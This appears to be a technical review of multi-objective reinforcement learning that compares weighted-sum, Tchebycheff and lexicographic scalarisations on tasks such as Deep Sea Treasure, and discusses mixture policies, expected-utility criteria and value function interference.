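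Experimental results match the calculation. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, trained agents with eleven evenly spaced weights and found only two outcomes, (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64). These are the discounted returns (γ = 0.9) for reaching the nearest and deepest treasures. One baseline method in *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) also found only the extremes.

Discounting at 0.9 moves the jump to a weight of about 0.30, but still no weight makes any of the treasures in between optimal. It also removes the treasure of 24 from the front, because that treasure is now worth 6.78 with a time penalty of 7.46, while the treasure of 16 is worth 6.89 with a penalty of 6.13. Shah and Jeewa still count ten optimal outcomes, although there are only nine at this discount factor.

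Other researchers have changed the treasures so that weighted sums can find more of them. In a "convex" version listed in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient*, value also rises with distance: the four nearest treasures are worth 0.7, 8.2, 11.5 and 14.0, the next three are worth 15.1, 16.1 and 19.6, and the deepest three are worth 20.3, 22.4 and 23.7. With the distances unchanged, each treasure is the only best choice at some weights, except the one worth 20.3, which lies exactly on the line between its two neighbors and can only tie with them. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a redesigned map on which, with γ = 0.95, each treasure is best for about a tenth of the possible weights. A method that relies on weighted sums may therefore do well on one version of Deep Sea Treasure and badly on another.

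### What mixing adds

The answer changes if the submarine may choose its policy at random. *Constructing stochastic mixture policies for episodic multiobjective reinforcement learning tasks* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2009) studied mixture policies. Under a mixture policy, the agent picks one of several deterministic policies at random at the start of a run and then follows it, like the operator who tosses a coin between Express and Green.

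Suppose the submarine heads for the deepest treasure with probability q and otherwise takes the nearest. On average, it collects 1 + 123q in 1 + 18q moves. With q = 13/18, it averages 14 moves and collects 89.8, whereas going straight to the treasure 14 moves away collects only 50. The last column of the table gives the corresponding figure for every distance. Mixtures dominate all eight treasures in between, so those treasures are no longer on the front once the submarine may randomise. The front is now the straight line between the two extremes, both of which the weighted sum has found.

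Roijers and colleagues prove that mixing the policies in a convex coverage set is enough to produce the whole front for discounted problems in general. A policy beyond the outer edge formed by the mixtures would have a higher weighted sum than every mixture at some weights. This is impossible because some deterministic stationary policy does at least as well at those weights, and no deterministic stationary policy lies beyond the edge.

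Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for stationary policies that may randomise at every step rather than only once at the start. They show that the value vectors of these policies form a convex set, which has no dents. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, cite this result as showing that training with a weighted sum can reach any point on the front.

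By contrast, *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) describes weighted sums as limited to the convex regions of the front. Both descriptions can be right because they apply to different kinds of policy. The front for deterministic policies can have concave regions that a weighted sum can't reach. Allowing randomised policies removes these regions.

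A mixture of policies can be worse than a single policy. In the convex version of Deep Sea Treasure, choosing between the nearest and deepest treasures with a fair coin toss yields an average of 12.2 in 10 moves, which is worse than going straight to the treasure worth 16.1 in 9 moves. Roijers and colleagues therefore advise mixing only policies that are neighbours on the outer edge. Going to the treasure worth 16.1 three-quarters of the time and the one worth 19.6 the rest of the time also takes 10 moves on average, but yields about 17.0.

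### When chance is unacceptable

Mixing improves the average, but no single run has the average outcome. A submarine that averages 14 moves by mixing makes either 1 or 19 on any given trip. If it has fuel for only 15 moves, it runs out on 72% of its trips. The best plan is then to fetch the treasure of 50 every time, but a weighted sum never selects that plan.

Suppose a doctor is choosing among three drugs. Drug A scores 10 for relief and 0 for freedom from side effects, drug B scores the reverse, and drug C scores 4 on both. Tossing a coin between A and B averages 5 on both, which is better than C, but no patient gets that average. Someone who wants moderate relief with moderate side effects should take C, but a doctor who compared the drugs only by weighted sums would never recommend it. The patient may also object to the coin toss and expect the doctor to have a reason for the choice.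 Doctors do assign treatments by chance in clinical trials, but with the patients' consent and to find out which treatment is better.

In other applications, the average over many runs is what matters. Cassimon and colleagues contrast a search for a good neural network design, which someone runs once for a single result, with traffic-light control, which has to work well repeatedly. Roijers and colleagues think most applications give no reason to rule out random choices in advance.

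Missing a policy also does no harm if the user values outcomes by a weighted sum. Someone who would always give up 5 units of treasure to save a move never wants one of the eight treasures in between, because the deepest is always better. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a user needs the full Pareto front only if the policy must be deterministic and the utility function might not be a weighted sum. In every other case they consider, a convex coverage set is enough. They say that, to their knowledge, nobody had made this explicit before, even though the Pareto front is the most common definition of a solution in the field.

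### Ties at the critical weight

Even when a randomized policy is acceptable, an engineer who wants a mixture usually can't get it by adjusting the weights. At w = 18/141, the nearest treasure, the deepest treasure and every mixture of the two have the same score. An ordinary solver picks one highest-valued action in each cell, so it returns a policy that always goes to one of the two treasures, and a rounding error may decide which. The submarine takes the nearest treasure at a weight of 0.127 and the deepest at 0.128. No weight gives a mixture that averages 14 moves a higher score than every alternative.

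So although every point on the front has the highest weighted sum at some weights, training with those weights may still produce a different point. Breaking ties at random doesn't solve this. Flipping a fair coin in the starting cell gives an average of 62.5 units of treasure in 10 moves, which may not be the compromise the user wanted.

The direct remedy is to use weighted sums only to find the extremes, then set the odds by hand. A user who wants an average of 14 moves can work out that q must be 13/18. The user then states a target instead of a weight, which many people would find easier.

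Another remedy is to change the reward so that there are no ties. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, analyse problems in which the agent is penalised for departing from a reference policy. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the agent explores enough, each weight then has exactly one best policy, and that policy changes smoothly with the weight.

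Their formula for a single choice can be applied to the two extreme treasures. If the reference policy picks each half the time, the probability of going deep is

q(w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(141w − 18)/β))

With β = 10, the submarine goes deep 40% of the time at w = 0.1, 50% at the critical weight and 73% at w = 0.2. A smaller β makes the change more abrupt, and as β approaches 0 the jump returns.

With the penalty, any mixture in this range can be reached by choosing a weight, but the penalty also changes what the agent optimizes. Even with all the weight on time, the submarine goes deep with 14% probability. If all ten treasures were available, it would sometimes pick the ones in between, so its average outcome would fall short of the front for the original rewards.

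### Why even weights give uneven results

Engineers who want a varied set of policies often try evenly spaced weights, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. On the convex version of Deep Sea Treasure, these eleven weights find only six of the ten treasures. The three lowest weights all select the nearest treasure, and the four highest all select the deepest. That leaves four weights for the other eight treasures, and when the weight is 0.5, the treasures worth 15.1 and 16.1 tie.

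The same thing happens when the best policy changes smoothly. In the example with β = 10, moving the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the probability of going deep by 33 percentage points, while moving it from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the probability by about 0.1 percentage points. The average treasure and average number of moves are halfway between their values at w = 0 and w = 1 when the weight is about 0.15.

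Jiang and colleagues describe this in terms of speed. As the weight w goes from 0 to 1, the solution moves along the front at a varying speed v(w). Integrating the speed from 0 to w gives the distance covered, s(w), and Φ(w) = s(w)/s(1) is the fraction of the front covered. The weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1 give N + 1 solutions evenly spaced along the front.

Nobody knows Φ before solving the problem, so their algorithm, SURF, starts with evenly spaced weights and trains briefly at each one. It measures the distances between neighbouring solutions, uses them to update its estimate of Φ, and moves the weights to match. It then continues training from the solutions it already has. For two objectives, and under conditions that guarantee a smooth front, Jiang and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of Φ falls to a level proportional to 1/N².

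Evenness here is the longest gap between neighbouring solutions divided by the shortest, so 1 means the gaps are all equal. Every method that required training had the same training budget.

| Task | Even weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 17.2 | 1.45 |
| Fishwood (catching fish or collecting wood) | 1.75 | 1.12 |
| Mountain car (saving time or effort) | 75.0 | 3.75 |

SURF also doubled the hypervolume on Deep Sea Treasure, so the solutions covered the front better as well as more evenly. On Fishwood, even weights already worked well and the hypervolume hardly changed. The mountain car figures are rough because results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 97 for even weights.

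Evenly spread solutions are not necessarily good ones. On Deep Sea Treasure, a method that blends the parameters of already trained models had an almost perfect evenness ratio of 1.04, but its solutions were not on the Pareto front.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for summary quality and another for factual accuracy. The ratio fell from 5.9 to 2.9, but this is weaker evidence because the standard deviation for SURF was 5.4. A second measure of uneven spacing, which varied less, also fell by about half.

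### Following the front exactly

Optimistic Linear Support calculates which weights to try instead of guessing them. At each step, it solves an ordinary MDP at the weight where the current set of policies could improve the most. On the original Deep Sea Treasure, it could start with one weight near 0 and one near 1, which give the two extreme policies. The next weight to try is 0.128, where their scores are equal. Solving the problem there gives no score above −0.74, so the search ends. Because the best score is a convex function of the weight, no other policy can do better between the weights already tried. Solving the MDP at three weights therefore proves that the coverage set is complete, which Shah and Jeewa's results at eleven weights could only suggest.

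This method finds the corners of the front but not the edges and faces that connect them. With two objectives, joining neighbouring corners with straight lines is enough. With three or more, the front can include flat faces as well as edges, and the list of corners doesn't directly show which corners share an edge or face. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, give an example with only four states, three actions and three objectives. An edge connects one corner to the rest of the front, but none of the flat faces that meet at that corner is on the front.

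In almost all discounted problems, the policies at neighbouring corners provably differ in only one state. If two policies differ in one state, changing the probabilities of their actions there moves the value vector along a straight line. If they differ in several, changing the probabilities in all of those states together almost always traces a curve, which can't be an edge. The two extreme policies in Deep Sea Treasure fit this pattern because they need to differ only in the starting cell, where one moves to the adjacent treasure and the other heads for the deepest.

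Their algorithm uses this to move from corner to corner:

1. Solve one ordinary MDP with any positive weights to find a first corner.
2. Evaluate every policy that differs from this one in a single state, and discard the dominated ones.
3. Build the smallest convex shape that contains the remaining value vectors and the current corner, and list its faces and edges that meet at the corner.
4. Keep those that have the highest weighted sum for some set of positive weights, and add any new corners on them to the list of places to visit.

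The search repeats steps 2 to 4 until no corners are left to visit. It resembles Mifrani and Noll's method for problems with a fixed number of steps, but it returns the edges and faces as well as the efficient deterministic policies at the corners.

A problem with eight states and seven actions has more than 5.7 million deterministic policies, but each policy has only 48 neighbours. Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on problems up to this size with three objectives, and it found every face of the front. A method that compared all the deterministic policies soon became impractical as the number of actions grew.

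These are still tiny problems, and the algorithm requires the transition probabilities. It has to evaluate every neighbour of every corner. That means 180 policies per corner in Deep Sea Treasure, which has 60 cells and four actions, and millions in a problem with a million states. The proof also assumes that a run may start in any state, but the submarine always starts in the same cell.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* extends the result to long-run average costs and gives a formula for the odds. Suppose policies 1 and 2 differ only in state i, and spend fractions ν₁ and ν₂ of their time there. To reach the point on the edge that gives policy 1 a share b, the agent should take policy 1's action in state i with probability

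α = bν₁ / (bν₁ + (1 − b)ν₂)

For example, let ν₁ = 0.8 and ν₂ = 0.2. To land halfway between the two policies, the agent must take policy 1's action 80% of the time, not 50%. Under policy 1 it returns to state i after 1.25 steps on average, compared with 5 steps under policy 2, so each choice of policy 2's action affects four times as many steps.

With K objectives, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies reaches any point on the front. In one application, a sensor balances transmission energy against the accuracy of a distant receiver's estimates. Every corner of the front in this problem corresponds to a threshold policy, so one can compute the whole front without solving any MDP.

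## What changes when the utility is not a weighted sum?

Under a weighted sum, an extra unit of an objective is always worth the same, however much of it the user already has. Many preferences don't work like that. For example, a council may care a great deal about the first few units of pollution avoided and hardly at all about the tenth. Other utility functions can express such preferences, but with them an agent can no longer score each step separately and add up the scores. It also starts to matter whether the user cares about the average outcome or each individual outcome.

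### Preferences that no weights express

Suppose the council insists on at least 5 units of both travel time saved and pollution avoided. Express (8, 3) and Green (4, 7) each miss one target, and only Hybrid (5, 5) meets both. But no choice of weights gives Hybrid the highest weighted sum. Roijers and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients who want different minerals, even if it would not be the most valuable site at any prices.

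Strict priority is another such preference. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018) gives the example of a company that cares about the environment only as long as this doesn't cost it a cent of profit. Under a weighted sum with any positive weight on the environment, a large enough environmental benefit would outweigh a cent. With finitely many policies to compare, a small enough weight prevents this, but the same weight may fail in another problem.

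No utility function can represent strict priority over every possible outcome. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) credits this result to Debreu. Suppose a function u(x, y) did represent it, with profit x first and environmental benefit y second. For every x, u(x, 1) would have to exceed u(x, 0), which leaves a gap between the two numbers. Gaps for different profits could not overlap, because any higher profit beats any lower one. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as possible profits. But if profit can be any real number, there are more possible profits than fractions.

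Users may also want fairness between objectives. Hayes and colleagues describe Lorenz dominance, which sorts each vector's values from lowest to highest, replaces them with running totals and checks the results for Pareto dominance. Express becomes (3, 11), Green (4, 11) and Hybrid (5, 10). Green therefore dominates Express, although equal weights would score them the same. Green and Hybrid remain incomparable because Hybrid is more even but has a lower total. The test makes sense only if the objectives are interchangeable, as when each one is the benefit to a different person.

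### Three rules and the policies they favour

The minimum rule scores a policy by its lowest component. It favours balanced policies, because improving anything except the weakest objective does not raise the score. A policy with the vector (5, 9) would score the same as Hybrid despite dominating it, so a user who wants to guarantee an efficient policy needs a way to break ties.

The Tchebycheff scalarisation measures how far a policy falls short of an ideal point p, which usually combines the best achievable values on each objective. For the transport operator this is (8, 7), with Express's travel time and Green's pollution. For a value vector v, the score is

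ψ(v) = −max over i of wᵢ|pᵢ − vᵢ| − ε Σ wᵢ|pᵢ − vᵢ|, summing over objectives i

The first term is the largest weighted shortfall, so the rule favours policies that do not fall far short on any objective. This resembles Daellenbach and De Kluyver's minmax rule for choosing routes. The second term, with its very small ε, breaks ties so that a dominating policy always scores higher, provided no policy exceeds the ideal point.

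Thresholded lexicographic ordering ranks the objectives by priority and caps all but the last at a threshold. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári introduced it in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998) with the example of a hungry donkey halfway between two plates of food. If the donkey goes to one plate, someone may steal the other. It can't bear to lose either, so it stays put and starves. A sensible compromise is to eat enough to survive while losing as few plates as possible. Ranking food first and capping it at the survival amount achieves this, because all policies that keep the donkey alive then tie on food, and the number of thefts decides between them. Without the cap, a policy that provided slightly more food would be preferred no matter how many thefts it allowed.

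The table applies the three rules to the transport policies. The Tchebycheff scores use equal weights of 0.5 and ε = 0.01. The last column puts pollution first, with a threshold of 3.

| Policy | Minimum | Tchebycheff | Capped pollution, then time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express (8, 3) | 3 | −2.02 | 3, 8 |
| Green (4, 7) | 4 | −2.02 | 3, 4 |
| Hybrid (5, 5) | 5 | −1.525 | 3, 5 |
| Diesel (6, 2) | 2 | −2.535 | 2, 6 |

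Hybrid wins under the minimum and Tchebycheff rules. Express wins under the thresholded ordering because it just meets the pollution threshold and saves the most time. Hybrid won under that ordering with the earlier threshold of 5. *gTLO* (2022) describes such orderings as a way to reach policies that weighted sums miss.

Perny and Weng (2010) point out in *On Finding Compromise Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* that Tchebycheff scores can reach any efficient policy. To select a particular policy, one can set each weight to the inverse of that policy's shortfall from the ideal on that objective, so that all its weighted shortfalls equal 1. For another policy's largest weighted shortfall to be smaller, that policy would have to be closer to the ideal on every objective, and would therefore dominate the first.

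In Deep Sea Treasure, for example, the ideal is a treasure of 124 in one move. The treasure of 50 takes 14 moves, so it falls short by 74 units of treasure and 13 moves. With weights of 1/74 and 1/13, the largest weighted shortfall for this treasure is 1. The next best option, the treasure of 74, has a largest shortfall of 16/13, or about 1.23. Minimizing the largest weighted shortfall therefore selects the treasure of 50, which no weighted sum selects.

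The weights still depend on the units of measurement, so Perny and Weng divide each weight by the distance between the objective's ideal value and an estimate of its worst value among efficient policies. Measuring time in hours instead of minutes then doesn't change which policy is chosen.

If the operator may choose randomly between Express and Green, the Tchebycheff rule also avoids the sudden jump that a weighted sum makes between them. Let w be the weight on time and q the probability of choosing Express. The weighted shortfalls are 4w(1 − q) on time and 4q(1 − w) on pollution. The rule minimizes the larger shortfall, which happens when the two are equal, at q = w. With a weight of 0.25 on time, the operator therefore chooses Express with probability 0.25, whereas a weighted sum would always select Green.

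Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, prove a general version of this for a smoothed Tchebycheff score:

u(v) = −τ log Σ exp(wᵢ(pᵢ − vᵢ)/τ), summing over objectives i

Here τ is a small number that controls the smoothing. For discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, each set of positive weights has exactly one best value vector, which is always efficient. This vector changes continuously with the weights, and varying the weights reaches every point on the front. The smoothing shifts the result slightly. With τ = 0.1 and a weight of 0.25 on time, the best mixture of Express and Green saves 4.89 units of time instead of 5.

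### Why the Bellman equation fails

A weighted sum gives the same result whether one adds the rewards first or scores each step first. Roijers and colleagues show that the Tchebycheff score does not. For example, an agent earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0), without discounting. The ideal point is (3, 3), both weights are 0.5 and ε is 0.01. The rewards add up to the ideal point, which scores 0. Scored separately, each step has one weighted shortfall of 1.5 and so scores −(1.5 + 0.01 × 1.5) = −1.515, for a total of −3.03.

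As with the council's two-day totals, an agent trained on the step-by-step scores would wrongly prefer to earn (1, 1) twice, for a total of −2.04.

The Bellman equation needs this additivity because it considers only future rewards when choosing an action. That works if

best u(past + future) = u(past) + best u(future)

With a weighted sum, the two sides are equal. Hayes and colleagues point out that they generally differ for other utility functions, so the best continuation can depend on what came before.

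Rodriguez-Soto gives an example with no randomness. In state s₁, the agent earns (1, 0) and moves to s₂, where it can earn either (2, 20) or (3, 1) before the process ends. The utility is a Tchebycheff score with the reference point (3.5, 20), weights of 1 and 1/19, and no ε term.

| Choice in s₂ | Total if it starts in s₁ | Score | Total if it starts in s₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 20) | (3, 20) | −0.5 | (2, 20) | −1.5 |
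| (3, 1) | (4, 1) | −1 | (3, 1) | −1 |

An agent that starts in s₁ should choose (2, 20), but one that starts in s₂ should choose (3, 1). A planner working backwards would solve s₂ first, choose (3, 1) and so get the plan from s₁ wrong. Rodriguez-Soto shows that this can also happen with a smooth, strictly increasing utility function, and that even a randomised policy can't be best from both states.

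Strict priority without thresholds avoids the problem, because adding the same past rewards to two vectors doesn't change which is higher on the first objective, or on the second if they tie on the first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents learning algorithms for strict priority and proves that they converge to the right policies.

Capping an objective brings the problem back, because the agent should stop pursuing that objective once it meets the threshold. Gábor and colleagues could not generally compute the capped value from a natural recursive equation, so they used a lower bound and acknowledged that this might lose the best policy. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few earlier methods for lexicographic tasks as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation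 doesn't apply to them. That description is fair for methods with thresholds but too broad for the 2022 algorithms.

Planners can still optimise some of these utilities without the Bellman equation. Perny and Weng find the best Tchebycheff score with a linear program over the same discounted frequencies of states and actions that earlier planners used. The program minimises a number z, plus the small ε term, and requires z to be at least as large as each weighted shortfall, so z equals the largest of them at the solution. The resulting policy may randomise and may depend on the starting state.

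Kubo and colleagues instead solve a series of problems with scalar rewards. In each round, they weight every objective by how much a small improvement in it would raise the utility, so an objective that has fallen far behind gets a high weight. They then improve the policy for those weights, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous policy, and recalculate the weights.

For some utility functions, no policy is best. In an example from Rodriguez-Soto, an agent makes one choice, between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The utility of an average outcome (x, y) is x/2 + y, plus a bonus of 1 if x is above zero. If the agent picks (1, 0) with probability p > 0, its utility is 2 − p/2, which increases as p gets smaller. But at p = 0 the bonus disappears and the utility drops to 1, so the agent can get as close to 2 as it likes but never reach it. If the utility is continuous, a finite problem always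 has a best policy for any given starting state.

### The average outcome or each outcome

Suppose a user's utility is the smaller of two rewards, and the user must choose between two policies. One has an even chance of earning (10, 0) or (0, 10), and the other always earns (4, 4). The gamble's average outcome is (5, 5), which has a utility of 5, compared with 4 for the sure option. But each possible outcome of the gamble has a utility of 0, so its average utility is also 0. The user should take the gamble if they care about the average outcome, and the sure option if they care about each outcome.

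The literature calls the utility of the average outcome, u(E[G]), the "scalarised expected return" (SER) and the average utility of the outcomes, E[u(G)], the "expected scalarised return" (ESR). Here G is the vector of returns from one run. *AETDICE* (2026) attributes the difference to scalarisation and expectation not commuting when the utility is nonlinear. Under the minimum rule, SER is never lower than ESR, because averaging can offset a bad result on one objective with a good result on the same objective from another run.

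The utility of the average suits a user who runs the policy many times and can offset bad runs against good ones. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter whose employer doesn't mind an occasional late arrival. If the employer instead fines every late arrival, the average utility is the right measure, as it is for a patient who will receive a treatment only once.

Repetition alone doesn't settle whether to judge the average outcome or each outcome separately. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé point out that a commute can be acceptable in time and comfort on average and still be miserable on many days. A transport operator might reasonably judge pollution by its yearly average while its passengers judge each journey separately.

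Mertens and colleagues argue that both measures, and a third that scores every step, can matter in the same problem. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances. A worker's daily dose is the task's toxicity multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus random variation. The utility falls steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a 30-day month.

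The most skilled worker gets an average dose of about 17.5 a day on the most toxic task. That is safe by the daily standard, but it adds up to 525 in a month, which is well over the monthly limit and which an employer who scored each day separately would miss.

Mertens and colleagues trained agents on each measure and got different schedules. The agents scored on each day kept workers on the tasks that matched their skills. Those scored on each month rotated workers so that everyone stayed near 400, while those scored on the average month often gave the least experienced worker the most toxic task.

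The schedules are weaker evidence than the arithmetic because a different algorithm learned the schedule for each measure. Under the paper's formula, a worker at the monthly limit contributes 0.5 to the utility, so a month with all three workers at the limit scores 1.5. Keeping all three on the tasks that match their skills scores about 1.9, ignoring random variation. So the rotation was probably not the best schedule even by the utility it was meant to maximize.

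### When earlier rewards matter

If the utility of each individual outcome matters, an agent may need to remember what it has already earned. Roijers and colleagues give an example that uses the minimum rule. The agent reaches a state having earned either (5, 0) or (3, 3), and can then choose to earn either (4, 4) or (0, 5). The table shows the final totals and their scores.

| Already earned | Then (4, 4) | Then (0, 5) |
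|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (9, 4), score 4 | (5, 5), score 5 |
| (3, 3) | (7, 7), score 7 | (3, 8), score 3 |

The agent should choose (0, 5) in the first case and (4, 4) in the second, although it is in the same state both times. If the two histories are equally likely, an agent that remembers which one occurred gets an average utility of 6. Always choosing (4, 4) gives 5.5, always choosing (0, 5) gives 4, and choosing between them with a fair coin gives 4.75.

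If only the average outcome counts, flipping the coin does as well as using memory. Both give an average total of (6, 6), since both choose (4, 4) half the time. This agrees with a theorem in Rodriguez-Soto's paper that if a best policy exists for the utility of the average outcome from a given starting state, some stationary policy, possibly randomised, is equally good.

Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé use a more everyday example, in which a cook has limited time to catch fish in a river and gather wood in a forest. Each attempt to catch a fish succeeds 10% of the time, and each attempt to gather wood succeeds 90% of the time. Walking to the forest takes one step, and grilling a fish takes two pieces of wood. With five steps left, a cook who has caught two fish should leave for the forest, because grilling both takes four pieces of wood. A cook with no fish should keep fishing a little longer,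 because wood alone doesn't make a meal.

The cook could instead toss a coin beforehand to decide whether to spend the whole evening gathering fish or wood. On average this yields some of both, but on any particular evening there is nothing to eat.

To plan for cases like these, Peng, Tian and Fain extend the Bellman equation to account for both time and the reward accumulated so far (*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*). The agent applies the utility once, to the final total, and works backwards from there.

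### Six cases and their solutions

Roijers and colleagues sort multi-objective problems by three questions: whether the utility is a weighted sum, whether the user needs one policy or a set to choose from later, and whether the agent may randomise. Randomising makes no difference when the utility is a weighted sum, so the three questions give six cases instead of eight.

| Utility | One policy, deterministic | One policy, may randomise | Several policies, deterministic | Several policies, may randomise |
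|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | One deterministic stationary policy | Same | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies | Same |
| Any increasing function | One deterministic policy that may change over time | One mixture of deterministic stationary policies | Pareto coverage set, including policies that change over time | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies |

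**Weighted sum, one policy.** The problem becomes an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic stationary policy is optimal.

When the utility is a weighted sum and the solution can include several policies, the user needs a best policy for each possible choice of weights. For the transport operator, the Express and Green policies are enough.

When utility increases with each objective and only a single deterministic policy is allowed, the best policy may have to vary its actions over time. In White's one-state example with γ = 0.9, suppose utility is the lowest discounted return across the objectives. Alternating between actions A and B then gives a utility of 14.2, compared with 10 for always choosing the compromise action C.

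Suppose the utility is increasing and the agent must use one policy, which may randomise. In the same example, the agent can toss a fair coin at the start to decide whether to always choose A or always choose B. Its average outcome is (15, 15), which scores 15, more than alternation scores.

When utility increases with each objective and the solution can include several deterministic policies, the user needs a Pareto coverage set, which contains a policy for every value vector on the Pareto front. A smaller set is not enough in general, because any Pareto-optimal policy can be the best under the Tchebycheff score for some weights.

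If the utility is increasing and we want several policies, which may randomise, a convex coverage set is enough, because the user can mix its policies later to reach the rest of the front.

The entries for increasing utilities assume that the average outcome matters. If each run matters instead, the coin toss in White's example scores 0 every time, because one objective always gets nothing, while alternation still scores 14.2. *Distributional multiobjective decision making* (2023) notes that even the full Pareto front may then leave out the best policy. For example, the earlier gamble's average of (5, 5) dominates the sure (4, 4), so the sure option is not on the front, although it is better under the minimum rule when each outcome matters.

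In 2021, Hayes and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet defined a coverage set for users who care about each outcome. The 2023 paper proposes comparing whole distributions of returns instead of their averages. One policy then rules out another only if their distributions differ and, for every pair of levels, the first is no more likely than the second to leave both objectives at or below those levels. The gamble doesn't rule out the sure option because it has a 50% chance of earning nothing on the first objective and at most 10 on the second, while the sure option has no chance of this.

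## What do experiments show about the policies that different scalarisations produce?

With suitable weights, the Tchebycheff rule can select any efficient policy, whereas a weighted sum can select only some. These results describe the best policy under each rule, which a learning agent still has to find by trial and error. In experiments, the Tchebycheff rule does not always produce better policies.

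### Two, three and nine treasures

Shah and Jeewa compared three learners in Deep Sea Treasure, including the weighted-sum learner that found only two outcomes. All three use Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run return of each action in each state and corrects its estimates after every step. The weighted-sum and Tchebycheff learners store one vector for each action and choose the action that scores best under their respective rules. Each needs a separate training run for every set of weights. The third learner, Pareto Q-learning, stores a set of undominated vectors for each action, much as White's recursion does for each state, so a single run can find many policies.

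The table gives averages over ten trials, in which the first two learners used the same eleven evenly spaced weights as before:

| Learner | Outcomes found | Hypervolume | Distance from the known front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 | 4.12 |
| Tchebycheff | 3 | 779.3 | 3.61 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 | 0.14 |

Pareto Q-learning found the whole front. It missed only the treasure worth 24, which is not on the front once rewards are discounted. It settled after about 60,000 steps, compared with about 150,000 for the other two learners.

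Most of the difference does not show up in hypervolume. The weighted sum finds only two of the nine outcomes but still scores 97% of the maximum, because the reference point allows a time penalty of 50 and the deepest treasure alone covers about 96% of the area. Despite this high score, the weighted sum offers no policy for someone who wants a compromise between the two extremes.

The Tchebycheff learner should have found more than three outcomes. If we score every treasure directly, using Shah and Jeewa's ideal point (4 units above the best discounted value on each objective), the eleven weights select five treasures, worth 1, 5, 16, 50 and 124. The even spacing of the weights therefore explains only some of the missing outcomes. Shah and Jeewa suspect that scalarisations favour certain regions of the front. Another likely cause is that the agent scores only the rewards still to come, which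 can mislead it when the utility is not a weighted sum.

The results were also unstable. The third outcome was usually the treasure of 3, but in some runs it was the treasure of 2 or 74. Both scalarised learners found outcomes during training and later lost them. The tables give averages without any measure of spread, so the small difference in hypervolume between these two learners is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

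The ranking reversed in a second task, Four-Room, where collecting each of three kinds of shape is a separate objective. With 64 sets of weights, the weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.4, compared with 49 for the Tchebycheff rule. It also found more outcomes, 12 against 9 in the results table (14 against 11 in the text). The weighted sum's policies mostly collected red circles, while the Tchebycheff policies were more varied but rarely did well on all three objectives. The task was too large for Pareto Q-learning and its true front is unknown, so we can't tell what share of the front either rule recovered.

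### When two good outcomes average to a bad one

*Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) identifies a problem called value function interference, which can affect agents like the Tchebycheff learner. Two outcomes with very different vectors can have the same utility, and if the agent averages the vectors, the average may have a much lower utility than either.

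In one deterministic example, an agent in state A can go to state B or state C, and then chooses a final action. There are three objectives, and the utility is twice the first minus the product of the other two.

| Route | Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| B, then the first action | (7, −1, −5) | 14 − 5 = 9 |
| B, then the second action | (7, −5, −1) | 14 − 5 = 9 |
| C, then the better action | (8, −3, −3) | 16 − 9 = 7 |

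The agent should go to B, where both actions are equally good. Q-learning agents usually break ties at random, so over many visits their estimate for going to B approaches the average of the two outcomes, (7, −3, −3). That vector has a utility of only 14 − 9 = 5, so the agent goes to C and gets 7 instead of 9.

The average accurately describes what happens when the agent tosses a coin in B, but the agent wrongly treats the coin toss as unavoidable when it could always choose the same action. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem, because if two vectors have the same weighted sum, every average of them has that sum too.

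Vamplew and colleagues ran 100 trials of 500 episodes for each combination of learning rate and exploration rate. With random tie-breaking, most trials ended with the wrong policy over a large range of settings, especially at middling learning rates. This happens because the estimate for B moves along the line between the two outcomes, and its utility is above 7 near the ends of that line but below 7 on the middle 71%. A low learning rate tends to keep the estimate near one end, and a high one makes it jump between the ends, but a middling one often leaves it in the middle.

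Always breaking ties in favour of the first action gave 1,493 fewer wrong trials, almost 30% of all trials. This rule also slightly biases the agent towards B, so Vamplew and colleagues repeated the test with a rule that favours the second action. That still gave 1,385 fewer wrong trials, so the bias explains only a small part of the improvement.

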